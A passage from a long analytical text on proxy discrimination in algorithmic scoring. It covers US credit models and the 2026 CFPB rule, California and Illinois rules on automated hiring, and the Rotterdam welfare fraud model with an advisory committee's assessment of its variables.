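Unlike race, age correlated fairly strongly with several of the model's features. Young people, for example, cannot have long credit histories. The Federal Reserve re-estimated the weights while controlling for age and traced much of the resulting change in scores to one feature, the average age of a person's accounts.

The study found that the original model gave this feature too little weight, which slightly lowered the scores of people aged 62 or older and slightly raised those of people under 30.

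Leaving age out of a model can make a feature that correlates with age look less predictive than it is. Suppose that old accounts reduce the risk of default by 10 percentage points among people of the same age, and that older people are 4 points more likely to default than younger people with the same record. If the share of older people is 50 points higher among those with old accounts, a model without age would estimate the reduction at only 10 − 0.5 × 4 = 8 points, because the higher risk of older people partly offsets the effect of having old accounts.

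The researchers considered either dropping the feature or keeping it and using the weights re-estimated in the age-controlled model. The table shows how each change would affect average scores. The figures for dropping the feature cover people with established records and no serious payment problems, while those for re-estimating all the weights cover everyone.

| Group | Drop average age of accounts | Re-estimate the weights controlling for age |
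| --- | --- | --- |
| Under 30 | +5.4 | −0.4 |
| Recent immigrants | +6.7 | −0.7 |
| 62 or older | about −2 (inferred from the change in the gap) | +1.5 |

The two remedies change each group's scores in opposite directions. Dropping the feature would eliminate the proxy but further lower the scores of older people, whom the proxy effect had already harmed. The Federal Reserve called this counterproductive. Applying the age-controlled weights to this feature alone would remove almost all of the advantage for younger people and recent immigrants, but only about half of the disadvantage for people aged 62 or older, so other features must also have contributed to that disadvantage.

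Recent immigrants have a better case for dropping the feature. Their short US records made them look like much younger borrowers, so their scores understated how reliably they repaid. Removing the features related to length of history would have reduced the model's ability to distinguish good and bad borrowers from 73.0 to 72.8 on a 100-point scale. The Federal Reserve pointed out that, although this loss seems small, many more individual scores would become less accurate than more accurate. It preferred to add information, such as rent payments and credit records from immigrants' home countries.

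A lender that openly deducted 1.5 points from everyone aged 62 or older would violate Regulation B. If the weight on account age produced the same average deduction, the issue would be disparate impact, and the lender could defend the weight as a business need.

### The lenders' argument

Upstart says that counting every correlated variable as a proxy is "too broad a definition", because even traditional credit scores correlate with demographic attributes. It calls a variable a proxy only if the variable's predictive power comes mostly from its correlation with a protected group. Upstart has a commercial interest in this narrower definition, because it sells lenders a model that uses more data than traditional credit scores do.

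Its example is a model that finds that people called James and Mary repay less often than people called Michael and Jessica. The first two names were popular in the 1950s and the others in the 1990s, so the model would be using the names to estimate age. Among people of the same age, the names would not help predict repayment.

Upstart tests each variable with the same within-group comparison that separated Feature 1 from Feature 2. It uses default and early repayment as the targets and estimates race from surname and location. If most of a variable's predictive power disappears within the groups, the company treats the variable as a possible proxy.

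Correlation with a protected attribute is not enough reason to exclude a feature. *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions* (2025) notes that income, debt and credit scores all correlate with race and that lenders routinely use them to predict repayment. A lender that excluded all three would know very little about an applicant's ability to repay. But lenders' current use of credit scores does not show that they should use them, or that a new variable is equally relevant.

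Upstart's definition is also more lenient than the Federal Reserve's, because it requires "mostly" where the Federal Reserve required "at least in part". The third feature in the insurance example, which lost exactly half its 12-point gap within each group, would pass Upstart's test. Average age of accounts would presumably pass too, because it becomes more predictive when the lender controls for age.

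According to *Equalizing Credit Opportunity in Algorithms* (2022), some researchers consider a variable illegitimate if it still correlates significantly with race after they control for fundamental credit risk. Upstart instead checks whether a variable still predicts repayment among people of the same race. A variable could easily do that and still correlate with race among people with the same risk. The researchers' test is harder to carry out because a lender can't observe a borrower's fundamental risk directly and has to estimate it.

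### The dispute over education data

Upstart's model used data on applicants' education. In 2020, the Student Borrower Protection Center, a consumer group, reported that the company quoted a higher price to a hypothetical graduate of Howard University, a historically Black institution, than to an otherwise identical graduate of New York University.

A lender could answer that the university someone attended predicts income and repayment among borrowers of every race. If so, the feature would pass Upstart's test. Critics would object that two applicants with the same job, income and credit record should not pay different prices because of who their classmates were. Hellman's reasoning about women's colleges supports their objection, since scoring Howard graduates lower could express much the same thing as scoring Black applicants lower.

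The law firm Relman Colfax, which became the independent monitor of Upstart's fair lending practices, described in its initial report a process Upstart called normalization. The process aimed to treat students from minority-serving institutions and other institutions equally on average. Suppose a model would deduct an average of four points for minority-serving institutions and add an average of one for the others. Setting both averages to zero would remove the five-point difference but still let the lender distinguish between institutions within each category.

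This is a compromise between keeping and deleting the feature. It doesn't help Black graduates of low-rated, mostly white universities, but it does help white graduates of minority-serving institutions. It also requires the lender to classify universities by whom they serve, so it takes race into account more openly than the original feature did.

Upstart emphasised that its own analyses had found no fair lending violations. The monitor planned to test the model only after Upstart had made these changes, so its tests could show whether the revised model was fair, but not whether the consumer group had been right about the earlier one.

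### Green, yellow and red lists

Most lenders do not publish how they screen variables, so the interviews in *The Fair Lending Model* are a rare source of information. Interviewees described two stages. Reviewers first ask whether a variable is itself a protected characteristic and whether it is intuitively connected to creditworthiness. They then test whether it correlates strongly with a protected characteristic.

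Some institutions sort variables into three lists. Green variables have a clear and defensible relationship to credit, yellow ones need further analysis, and red ones are barred from models. The sorting combines a judgement about relevance with a statistical test, so a variable such as income can stay green despite its correlation with race, while an unfamiliar variable with the same correlation might be yellow or red.

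People who judge variables by intuition tend to accept familiar ones. One lawyer said that their bank saw little value in statistical tests when a model used only credit records and standard application information, partly because the bank wasn't sure what it would change as a result. Another institution compared a model's predictions with past default rates for Black and white borrowers, and considered the risk low if the model did not widen the gap between the two groups. That check would approve a model that reproduced past disparities.

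Regulators offered no numerical standard. The *Interagency Fair Lending Examination Procedures* (2009), a guide for federal bank examiners, has a one-sentence section headed "Disparate Impact and Credit Scoring Algorithms". The sentence tells examiners to consult their agency's supervisory staff, and it refers to disparate treatment instead of disparate impact.

Some of the people interviewed for *The Fair Lending Model* said that the lack of guidance gave them room to try better methods, while others said that it let their firms do the minimum. One engineer said that firms tested mainly for race and sex because regulators seemed satisfied with that, although the law also covers other characteristics. The study did not include smaller institutions, and people who work in compliance may describe their employers favourably, so actual practice could be weaker than these accounts suggest.

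### Searching for a less discriminatory model

When a model has a disparate impact, many lenders look for another that performs about as well with smaller differences between groups. Identifying such a less discriminatory alternative is also the complainant's last step in an employment case. Lenders compare whole models by their results, so they do not have to decide which features are proxies.

*Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions* gives the example of a lender whose model relies heavily on ZIP code. If a model based on credit scores costs about the same to use and discriminates less, the lender should choose it. Comparing the two models would show which one to use, but asking whether each variable is a proxy would not, because both correlate with race.

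The most common search method is to remove one feature at a time and retrain the model. This often fails because of redundant encoding. In the Federal Reserve's model, removing a single feature typically changed a group's average score by a point or less. An engineer quoted in *The Fair Lending Model* called the method "old school" and said it no longer works.

More thorough searches generate thousands of models with different features and settings. The lender discards those that perform more than, say, 1% or 2% worse than the best one, and of the rest, picks the model with the smallest disparity. For example, if the best model approves Black applicants at 70% of the rate for white applicants, and another with almost the same accuracy approves them at 82%, the lender would choose the second.

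The result depends on how much accuracy the lender will give up. Some firms accept no loss. One interviewee said modellers would call a change of 0.000001 in the AUC meaningful. Another thought this inconsistent, because firms let a model's performance decline by 2.5% or 5% before they retrain it, but would not accept a similar decline to reduce a disparity. Executives usually make the final decision, and they may reject an alternative as too expensive.

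Many firms also keep demographic data away from the people who build the models, to avoid any suggestion that they used race. One engineer said that when a model failed the disparate impact test, the builders "would just be told to change the model" without seeing the analysis. Another firm gave its builders a tool that estimated disparities but limited how often they could run it, so that they couldn't in effect recover the demographic information by repeatedly adjusting the model.

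### The 2026 change in federal rules

The legal pressure to search for alternatives weakened in 2026. On 22 April, the CFPB published *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a final rule stating that ECOA does not allow disparate-impact claims. The rule took effect on 21 July. Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026) describes this as the first such position in the nearly 50 years since the Act came into force.

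The CFPB argued that the Act lacks the effects language that the Supreme Court relied on in other discrimination laws. It also worried that the threat of liability led lenders to consider race when designing their policies. Most of the roughly 64,500 comments opposed the change. Opponents cited a 1976 Senate report stating that courts and agencies could look at the effects of a lender's practices and should use employment cases as a guide. The National Consumer Law Center's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* (2026) says that the rule "guts" the agency's fair lending enforcement.

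According to the CFPB, ECOA still prohibits neutral criteria that work as proxies, but only if a lender designed or applied them "with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging" people based on protected characteristics. This is essentially the intent test from *Feeney* and the Attorney General's memorandum, so it would not cover a program that learned by itself to use first names as a proxy for age.

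The word "advantaging" also affects lenders' attempts to help disadvantaged applicants. A lender that adjusted its treatment of minority-serving institutions to benefit Black applicants might now face a stronger objection under ECOA than one that marked down those institutions' graduates without any racial purpose. According to the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*, the rule also bars lenders from using race, colour, national origin or sex to decide who qualifies for special credit programmes meant to meet social needs. Using ZIP code instead to reach the same borrowers could violate the ban on intentional proxies.

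The rule leaves disparate-impact claims available under other laws. The Supreme Court held in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages, allows them, and some state laws do too. Courts may also reject the CFPB's interpretation of ECOA. The agency stresses that the Supreme Court has never decided whether ECOA prohibits disparate impact, while *The Fair Lending Model* says that courts have consistently found that it does. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework* (2026) says it is unclear whether courts will agree with the agency.

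Lenders may change their behaviour before courts settle the law. The people interviewed for *The Fair Lending Model* said that regular examinations by regulators influenced their work more than the threat of lawsuits did, and one lawyer said that without the legal risk "we wouldn't even do this review". But one commenter told the CFPB that banks would keep their compliance programmes because states and private parties could still sue. Any change will probably be greatest for credit cards and personal loans, which the Fair Housing Act generally doesn't cover.

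## Hiring rules in California and Illinois: a legal definition of a proxy and a ban on one variable

While federal agencies were moving away from disparate impact, California and Illinois added rules about proxies to their employment law. California defined the term "proxy", and Illinois singled out one variable, the ZIP code.

California's Civil Rights Council wrote the state's rules under the Fair Employment and Housing Act. They apply to employers with five or more employees and cover "automated-decision systems", such as software that screens résumés, analyses video interviews or directs job adverts to chosen groups. The rules took effect on 1 October 2025, according to the National Law Review.

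The California Civil Rights Council's *Final Unmodified Text of Proposed Employment Regulations Regarding Automated-Decision Systems* (2025) defines a proxy as a "characteristic or category closely correlated with a basis protected by the Act", where a "basis" is a protected attribute. This is a version of the correlation definition. It does not depend on intent, history or why the feature helps a prediction, so it does not distinguish Feature 1 from Feature 2 in the insurance example.

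Using a proxy is not unlawful in itself. The rules list proxies alongside employment tests and qualification standards as kinds of selection criteria. An employer breaks the law by using a criterion that discriminates on a protected basis, "subject to any available defense".

### How the wording changed

The California Civil Rights Council's first draft of its rules, *Proposed Modifications to Employment Regulations Regarding Automated-Decision Systems* (2024), defined a proxy as a "technically neutral" characteristic that only had to be "correlated" with a protected basis. In its *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2024), the Council cited a 1990 California appeals court decision about Johnson Controls, a battery maker that barred women who could have children from jobs involving lead. It also cited a White House document that described proxies as "highly correlated" with demographic features.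 Both sources involve a much closer link than the draft required.

The obvious objection to the first draft is that it would make almost any job requirement a proxy. A degree correlates with race, the ability to lift heavy boxes with sex, and years of experience with age. In their main letters on the draft, business groups complained that it was too broad but did not discuss its definition of a proxy. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) argued that the definition of an automated-decision system would cover nearly all software, and that companies taking reasonable precautions needed protection from lawsuits. The HR Policy Association, writing on behalf of more than 350 large companies in *Proposed Modifications to Employment Regulations Regarding Automated-Decision Systems* (2024), called the rules unnecessary because discrimination through AI was already illegal.

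Surnames can also be a proxy. In the California Civil Rights Council's *Minutes from Council Meeting on July 18, 2024* (2024), members of the Ambedkar King Study Circle, concerned about caste discrimination, pointed out that surnames often identify caste among people of South Asian background. They wanted employers to test their systems for this.

In October 2024 the Council dropped "technically neutral" and changed "correlated" to "closely correlated", but neither side was satisfied. CCIA, a trade association for technology companies, called the new phrase ambiguous in *Consideration of First Modified Text of Proposed Modifications to Employment Regulations* (2024) and asked for a definition its members could follow.

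Lawyers for employees also found "closely" vague, but they wanted a broader definition. In *Proposed Modifications to Employment Regulations Regarding Algorithmic Decisionmaking Tools* (2024), the California Employment Lawyers Association and six other groups proposed "associated with", because "correlated" might suggest that a worker had to prove the link to a mathematical standard. They also asked the Council to include combinations of characteristics, arguing that the draft would cover a ZIP code that indicates race but might not cover an inference from a large pool of data.

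The Council kept "closely correlated", set no threshold and did not add combinations. But it accepted another of the lawyers' requests, so a court can now consider a lack of anti-bias testing as evidence, not just the results of any testing.

The rules also apply to the automated system as a whole, so a rejected applicant can challenge its results without identifying the proxy. This lessens the problem of omitting combinations of variables, which looks serious because Yeom and colleagues found a strong proxy for race spread across 58 variables. Because "closely" has no fixed meaning, the main answer to the objection about ordinary job requirements is the employer's defence.

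### Business necessity, step by step

A claimant who challenges a rule for its effects must first show that it disadvantages a protected group. The rule's relevance to the job becomes an issue after that. Suppose an employer hiring junior analysts uses software that rejects everyone with more than ten years' experience. The software passes 150 of the 200 applicants under 40 to a recruiter, and 40 of the 200 applicants aged 40 or older.

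The claimant begins with those pass rates, 75% and 20%. California has adopted the federal Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, under which a group's selection rate is generally evidence of adverse impact if it is less than four-fifths of the highest group's rate. Here it is 27%. In California, a neutral practice with an adverse impact on people aged 40 or older creates a presumption of discrimination, so the claimant does not have to prove that anyone intended to exclude older people. It also does not matter whether experience is "closely" correlated with age. Employers must keep the system's data for four years, which should make the pass rates easier to establish.

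The employer must then show that the limit is job-related and consistent with business necessity. In California, this means that the limit must be necessary for the business to run safely and efficiently, and must serve an overriding legitimate purpose and actually achieve it. The employer might show that analysts take six months to train and that 40% of those with more than ten years' experience leave within a year, compared with 20% of the others, rather than just calling experienced applicants "overqualified", which would not be enough.

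The claimant can still win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative. For example, the employer could tell all applicants about the salary and duties, ask whether they still want the job, and give a short work test to those who do. Suppose this keeps turnover just as low and passes 70% of younger applicants (140) and 60% of older ones (120), so that the older group's pass rate is 86% of the younger group's. The experience limit would then be unlawful even though it was job-related.

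If turnover were clearly higher under the alternative, the employer could keep its limit, because the alternative must serve the purpose "equally well". The rules do not specify how large a difference is acceptable. Lenders face the same uncertainty when they compare alternative models.

Employers and workers' lawyers disagreed about who should prove this last point. The first draft required the employer to show that no equally effective, less discriminatory practice existed. At the July 2024 hearing, Ashley Hoffman of the California Chamber of Commerce objected that this shifted the burden of proof to employers, contrary to existing law. Ken Wang, speaking for the employment lawyers, replied that employers were in the best position to know what alternatives they had.

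The final general rule omits that requirement and refers only to "any available defense". For age claims, a job-related practice can still be unlawful "where it is shown" that a better alternative exists. The rule does not specify who must show this, but under the usual order of proof it would be the claimant. For disability claims, a criterion is still lawful only if, among other conditions, there is no less discriminatory alternative.

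Evidence that a criterion is job-related can also conceal a proxy. Suppose that people over 40 leave junior posts more often than younger people, regardless of experience. The limit would then be a proxy of the same kind as Feature 1, although the employer's turnover figures could look the same. The rules encourage anti-bias testing but do not specifically require comparisons within age groups, which would reveal the proxy.

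### Experience in federal age law

The claim about the ten-year limit would be harder to bring under federal law. In *Hazen Paper v. Biggins* (1993), the US Supreme Court considered a company accused of firing a 62-year-old man shortly before his pension vested. The Court held that an employer does not necessarily discriminate by age when it acts on years of service, even though the two are usually correlated, because a young employee can have served longer than an older one who joined recently. It did not rule out liability if the employer used pension status on the assumption that it indicated age.

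*Hazen Paper* concerned disparate treatment. In *Kleber v. CareFusion* (2019), a 58-year-old lawyer tried to bring a disparate impact claim after applying for a job that called for no more than seven years' experience. The federal appeals court that covers Illinois ruled that the Age Discrimination in Employment Act does not allow job applicants to bring such claims. California's rules expressly protect applicants, so they can make the three-step argument there.

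### Graduation dates and criminal records

California's rules treat asking an applicant for a graduation date like asking for a date of birth. Both are unlawful before hiring unless age is a "bona fide occupational qualification", meaning that the job requires someone of a particular age. An employer cannot defend asking for the date as it might defend an experience requirement, because it is not enough that the date helps to predict performance.

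The different treatment makes sense because years of experience can indicate what someone has learned as well as their age, while the date of a degree indicates little about ability beyond how long ago the person studied. An employer can ask about recent training directly.

However, two provisions in the California Civil Rights Council's age rules seem to conflict. One allows the business necessity defence for automated systems with an adverse impact on older applicants. The other treats any automated system that "limits or screens out older applicants" as discriminatory, except where the job genuinely requires someone of a particular age. Read literally, the second provision would deny the employer in the example its business necessity defence, because software applied the ten-year limit. One way to reconcile them would be to apply the stricter provision to absolute cut-offs and the other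 to systems that only lower an applicant's ranking, but the text does not draw this distinction.

Most California employers may not consider criminal history until they have made a conditional job offer. Before withdrawing the offer because of a conviction, an employer must assess whether it has a "direct and adverse relationship with the specific duties of the job". The employer has to consider how serious the offence was, how much time has passed and what the job involves. A drink-driving conviction would be much more relevant to a delivery driver's job than to an accountant's.

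California's individual assessment requires much more than the pretrial models in New York did, since they added the same number of points for a conviction in every case. A statistical link between convictions and poor performance would not be enough, because a California employer has to connect the applicant's own record to the specific job. But individual assessments take time, and two managers could reach different conclusions about the same record.

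### Illinois and ZIP codes

An amendment to the Illinois Human Rights Act, effective 1 January 2026, prohibits employers from using AI that has the effect of discriminating in recruitment, hiring, promotion and other employment decisions. The amendment also makes it a violation "to use zip codes as a proxy for protected classes".

The Illinois amendment does not define "proxy", so it is unclear whether correlation with race is enough to make a ZIP code one. If it is, an employer could hardly use ZIP codes at all. The words "as a proxy" suggest that the legislature meant to leave some uses open, since it could have banned ZIP codes outright. For example, a hospital might use ZIP codes to estimate whether an on-call surgeon could arrive within 20 minutes. Under Prince and Schwarcz's definition, that would not be proxy discrimination if travel time explained why the ZIP code was useful. Under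 an intent test, the ban would apply only if the hospital chose ZIP codes to select or exclude a protected group.

A rule that names one variable is easy to check, since an auditor can see whether a model uses ZIP codes. It is also easy to get around, because other variables, such as Evolv's commuting distance, a census tract or the name of an applicant's secondary school, can also carry information about race. Removing ZIP codes alone might therefore achieve little.

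The broader ban on discriminatory effects should cover most of these substitutes when an employer uses AI. An applicant could challenge a model based on commuting distance by showing that it disadvantages Black applicants, and would not have to argue that distance is equivalent to a ZIP code. The ZIP code provision matters most where the effect on a group is hard to measure, such as when an employer has few applicants.

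### State guidance and British advice

In September 2026, the attorneys general of 14 states, including California and Illinois, defended disparate impact law in the Massachusetts Attorney General's *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections*. They argued that the president and federal agencies cannot use executive orders or memoranda to change protections that Congress or the states have enacted. They also warned employers that a change in federal enforcement does not remove their duties under state law, though the guidance itself creates no new obligations.

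The attorneys general describe the justification for a disparate impact as "context-specific", and in hiring it can depend on the needs of a particular business or profession. A strength test that excludes more women than men might be justified for warehouse work but not for an office job. A feature's correlation with sex can be the same in both jobs while its relevance differs, so judging each case in context fits the business necessity test better than a fixed list of forbidden features.

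In Britain, the Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC) has examined an earlier stage of hiring, when platforms decide who sees a job advert. *Data Ethics Professionals #16*, the Open Data Institute's notice of a 2026 talk by the EHRC's AI compliance lead, describes the regulator's work with LinkedIn on targeted job adverts. It warns that a person's current employer, education or group memberships can act as hidden proxies. Targeting based on them could steer women towards care or administrative roles and men towards better-paid technical ones, even if nobody intended it.

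The EHRC's recommendations are aimed at the platforms and cover transparency, ways to report problems and fairness testing. British employers can defend indirect discrimination with an objective justification, but someone first has to notice the disadvantage. People who never see an advert do not apply, so they are missing from the pass rates that a claimant would compare. An employer could select female and male applicants at the same rate and still have a discriminatory process. It would need the platform's data to find out.

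## Rotterdam's welfare model: judging each variable by its relevance to the purpose

A public body could check whether each variable is relevant to its model's purpose before anyone complains, whereas an employer who pleads business necessity defends a criterion after a complaint. In *Risicoprofilering heronderzoek bijstandsuitkering* ("Risk profiling for social welfare re-examination"), El Aazani, Dechesne and colleagues (2023) assessed the relevance of 17 variables from a model that the Dutch city of Rotterdam had used to decide which welfare recipients to investigate.

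About 30,000 people in Rotterdam receive welfare, and the city regularly re-examines some of them to check that it is paying the right amount. It chose some at random, some for investigations of a particular theme and, from 2017 to 2021, others because a model gave them a high risk score. It investigated an average of about 1,000 of the highest-scoring people a year, according to Lighthouse Reports, the investigative journalism group that obtained the model. Some only had to send in documents such as bank statements, while others had home visits, in which investigators reportedly searched through laundry and counted toothbrushes. Lighthouse Reports' *Inside a Fraud Prediction Algorithm* says the city ended the benefits of hundreds of people with high scores.

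### 315 variables, but not ethnicity

The city built the model with the consultancy Accenture and retrained it every year. The target was whether earlier investigators had found a violation of the welfare rules, either deliberate fraud or an honest mistake. The 315 features included age, sex, neighbourhood, financial problems and caseworkers' impressions of a person's attitude and appearance.

The model consisted of 500 boosted decision trees with up to nine questions each, such as whether the person is female. Each tree gave the same value to everyone who reached the same endpoint. The training program built the trees one at a time, each correcting some of the errors left by the earlier ones. The model combined a person's values from all 500 trees into a score between 0 and 1. Unlike the New York bail models, it had no single weight for each feature, because the effect of one answer depended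 on the answers to other questions in the same tree.

According to the city's own evaluation, the model was 50% better than random selection at finding violations. Random checks found a violation in about 21% of cases, so a 50% improvement would raise that to about 32%. On that reading, about two thirds of the people the model selected had done nothing wrong.

The model's inputs did not include race, ethnicity or place of birth, according to an article from the Rainforest Journalism Fund. But around 20 of them concerned language, including which languages a person spoke and whether they had passed the Dutch test that welfare recipients have to take. Anyone with eight years of schooling in Dutch passes automatically. Dutch skills are an imperfect guide to origin, since many American migrants don't speak Dutch, but few of them receive welfare. Nationally, 51% of people on municipal benefits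 have a non-Western migration background and 9% have a Western one.

In 2021, the Rotterdam Court of Audit warned that using low literacy as a variable created a risk of proxy discrimination. The city then removed some, but not all, of the variables related to ethnicity. The Dutch government told the lower house of parliament that Rotterdam looked critically at whether its variables were useful and non-discriminatory. El Aazani and colleagues later took a similar approach, so the difficulty lies in how to apply it.

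### How the journalists tested the model

Lighthouse Reports compared groups in two ways. The journalists first measured how often real people in each group in the training data exceeded the high-risk threshold, which they set at the top 10% of scores. They then made copies of the data and changed only one characteristic for everybody. For example, they scored the same people once as men and once as women.

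| Characteristic | Comparing real people | Changing only this characteristic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Not having passed the Dutch test | Almost twice as likely to be high-risk as those who had passed | More than 1.5 times as likely as with a pass 720 days earlier |
| Being a parent | 1.7 times the expected share of the high-risk group | 1.09 times the expected share, for one child |
| Being a woman | Average score 0.01 higher than men's | Average score almost 0.02 higher; 1.25 times as likely to be high-risk |

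Parenthood itself explained only a small part of the difference between parents and other people. Most of the difference came from other features that parents tended to share, such as having been in a relationship. For women, by contrast, other features partly offset the effect of sex.

When the journalists changed all the variables for Dutch skills together, poor Dutch made people 2.22 times as likely to exceed the threshold. But Turkish speakers, like Dutch speakers, were under-represented in the high-risk group. Combining characteristics produced larger differences. People were more than five times as likely to exceed the threshold when everyone in the data was recast as a migrant mother as when everyone was recast as a single Dutch man.

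These results show that the model used language, but not why language helped its predictions. The city withheld the outcomes of the investigations, so the journalists could not check whether people with poor Dutch made more errors than others of the same origin. Language might therefore have been like Feature 1 in the insurance example, which only revealed group membership, or like Feature 2, which would have been predictive even if it had not revealed group membership. Changing one characteristic at a time can also produce improbable profiles, such as someone over 60 with a very young child.

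The city accepted the general findings and concluded that the language variables were an unacceptable proxy for migrant background, although it noted that some residents born in the Netherlands also have low literacy. According to the Algorithm Register's *Re-examining benefit recipients*, the city then tried to develop a better model but gave up because it could not rule out bias related to origin. According to the same entry, the model did not process age, which is hard to reconcile with the city's internal evaluations, where age was by far the most important variable.

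### What happens to the people selected

Algorithm Audit, a Dutch non-profit foundation, brought together the committee's five members: a researcher from the Rotterdam ombudsman's office, the Amsterdam ombudsman, an alderman from Tilburg, and two academics who work on law, technology and governance. The committee met in June 2023, and Algorithm Audit presented its advice to the Dutch digitalisation minister on 29 November, according to Leiden University's *Algoprudence* (2023). Rotterdam did not commission the advice, which is non-binding and addresses municipalities throughout Europe.

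El Aazani and colleagues concluded that a city may use profiling to choose people for re-examination only under strict conditions. Before judging any variable, they asked what the city does with the people it selects. Officially, a re-examination is separate from a fraud investigation, which requires concrete evidence and has its own procedure. In practice, many recipients find the invitation stressful and feel that the city suspects them.

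The committee contrasted this with a re-examination designed as a service, in which officials help people correct mistakes in a complicated application. It thought a city offering such a service could use more variables, because being selected would harm people much less. But it judged the 17 variables on the assumption of a strict check, which was closer to actual practice.

The table gives its verdicts. The grounds marked "inferred" follow from the committee's general criteria, and its written argument supports the others directly.

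| Variable | Verdict | Main ground |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Missing an appointment without notice | Accepted | Indicates that the person is not cooperating enough |
| Reminders to supply information | Accepted | Related to cooperation (inferred) |
| Taking part in a programme leading to work | Accepted | Related to the conditions for receiving welfare (inferred) |
| Living arrangement, such as having a housemate or partner | Accepted | Related to the benefit a person is entitled to (inferred) |
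| Cost-sharing rule, which lowers benefits for adults who share a home | Accepted | Related to the benefit a person is entitled to (inferred) |
| Age | Accepted | There are established reasons to distinguish by age |
| Postcode or neighbourhood | Rejected | Proxy for origin |
| Low literacy | Rejected | Proxy for origin |
| Sex or gender | Rejected | Protected attribute |
| ADHD | Rejected | The law can prohibit using mental health |
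| Seeing a psychologist | Rejected | The law can prohibit using mental health |
| Sector of work experience | Rejected | Last year's job market is a poor guide to this year's |
| Assertiveness | Rejected | Subjective |
| Professional appearance | Rejected | Subjective |
| Number of children | Rejected | Weak connection with the purpose, or risk of proxy discrimination (inferred) |
| Reason for an appointment | Rejected | Unclear or weak connection with the purpose (inferred) |
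| Type of contact, such as email or telephone | Rejected | Unclear or weak connection with the purpose (inferred) |

Several of the rejected variables would be objectionable even if they did not correlate with a protected attribute. Two caseworkers could disagree about whether someone is assertive, and the committee doubted that a scoring protocol could ever remove this subjectivity. It also opposed storing such judgements indefinitely, since one argument with an official should not raise a person's risk score for life.

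The committee also rejected the type of model, boosted trees. A city using one could explain a selection only by stating how many trees led to the person's selection because of their age and how many because of their living arrangement. The committee wanted explanations such as "your age is between A and B and you have living arrangement C", which a person can understand and dispute. It recommended simpler methods such as logistic regression, combined with profiles written by experts and a continuous random sample.

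### The case for relevance

The committee's best-known criterion is relevance, and there is a stronger argument for it than the one the committee made. Almost every useful feature correlates with a protected attribute, as the New York bail data showed, and any threshold for a "strong" correlation is partly arbitrary. If correlation were enough to exclude a feature, Rotterdam would have to ignore missed appointments as soon as one ethnic group began to miss more of them.

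On this view, it would make more sense to ask whether a feature is relevant to the system's purpose. One test is to imagine a city where everyone has the same origin. Officials there would still want to know who shares a home, because the benefit amount depends on it, but they would have no use for a variable that only helped reveal ethnicity. Relevance also gives the city a reason it can offer the person concerned, who can then respond to it, for example by saying that a housemate moved out in March. On the strong version of the argument, any feature that passes this test is eligible, whatever it correlates with.

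El Aazani and colleagues held a weaker view, in which relevance is a minimum requirement, whereas in the strong version it is enough to make a variable acceptable. They thought a city could exclude variables that have no reasonable connection with welfare re-examination, but that the relevance of the remaining variables must still be weighed against the risk of proxy discrimination and other undesirable distinctions. They said this weighing could only be done one variable at a time.

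### Low literacy

The two versions give different results for low literacy. The committee accepted that people who have difficulty reading are more likely to make errors in a welfare application. This would be just as true if everyone in the city had the same origin, so the strong version would allow the variable. But the committee rejected it for strict checks.

Suppose, for example, that a city has 10,000 welfare recipients, of whom 2,000 have low literacy. In the low-literacy group, 20% have an error in their claim, compared with 10% of the other recipients, and within each group the error rate doesn't depend on migrant background. People with a migrant background make up 80% of the low-literacy group and 30% of the rest. The city can check 1,000 people, chosen either at random from all recipients or entirely from the low-literacy group.

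| | Random selection | Selection by low literacy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Errors found | 120 | 200 |
| People checked whose claims were correct | 880 | 800 |
| Of these, people with a migrant background | 344 | 640 |

Low literacy improves the selection considerably, for a reason unrelated to origin. It would not be a proxy here under Prince and Schwarcz's definition, because it predicts errors equally well among people of the same origin. It would also pass Sharma's test, because it is six times as common among people with a migrant background as among others, well below the factor of 19 he used for the Adult data. The committee called it a proxy only because it correlates strongly with origin.

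The objection to using it is that almost twice as many people with a migrant background then go through a stressful check for nothing (last row).

If the city sent the same 1,000 people an offer of help with their forms, the numbers in the table would be identical. But the 200 people with errors could correct them without a penalty, and the other 800 would receive an offer they didn't need. The committee saw legitimate reasons to use low literacy for this purpose. It also considered it more acceptable to use low literacy in internal research into why some groups struggle with their applications.

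Low literacy is equally relevant in both cases because it predicts the same errors for the same reason, but the selection does more harm in one case than in the other. This is good evidence that relevance alone does not explain the committee's verdicts, and that weighing relevance against harm matters at least as much.

### Age, and the idea that only choices should count

The committee rejected low literacy but not age, even though age is a protected attribute. It argued mainly that public bodies often distinguish by age for good reasons. Dutch cities, for instance, exempt people above the pension age from re-examination.

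The law supports treating protected attributes somewhat differently. *Algoritmes en Discriminatie* (Weerts, 2026), a study for the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, explains that courts apply the test of objective justification more strictly to some attributes than to others. American lenders are likewise allowed to include age in a credit score but not race.

However, an exemption for pensioners does not justify treating a 25-year-old as riskier than a 50-year-old, which is what Rotterdam's model did. Changing only a person's age could move the average score from 0.45 to 0.559, and the youngest people received the highest scores. The committee did not explain why young people would make more errors. The training data also included only 52 people under 27, when a representative sample would have included about 880. A city could accept age as a variable in principle and still have no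 good basis for using it as Rotterdam's model did.

The committee considered a simpler rule that would have let a city use only characteristics a person has chosen, on the principle that nobody should be judged by something they could not help. This would have excluded age. The committee rejected the rule because some unchosen characteristics, including age, can be legitimate grounds for a distinction, and because many characteristics that people could change in theory are not really up to them. For example, the rule would have allowed postcode, which is one of the clearest proxies for origin, even though people on welfare can rarely choose where to live.

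Religion raises a further difficulty, because a person can adopt or leave one, but few people would conclude that a city may therefore use it in a risk score.

### Who decides what the purpose is

A test of relevance gives a lot of power to whoever defines the purpose. Rotterdam told the journalists that it wanted to find changes in people's circumstances quickly, because the longer recipients are overpaid, the more unpleasant the outcome is for them. This makes the purpose sound like a service to recipients, but a recipient whose laundry an investigator has searched might describe it differently.

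The committee said that the difference between checks and support could not just be one of framing, since a city could otherwise justify using low literacy as a variable by calling its checks "support". It wanted cities to offer help that is easy to get, keep alternatives to online forms and treat errors first as failures of the system. It also suggested a small payment for people who cooperate. A city would therefore have to change how officials treat the people they select before it could use more variables. This requirement makes the purpose harder to manipulate, although someone outside the city still has to check what officials actually do.

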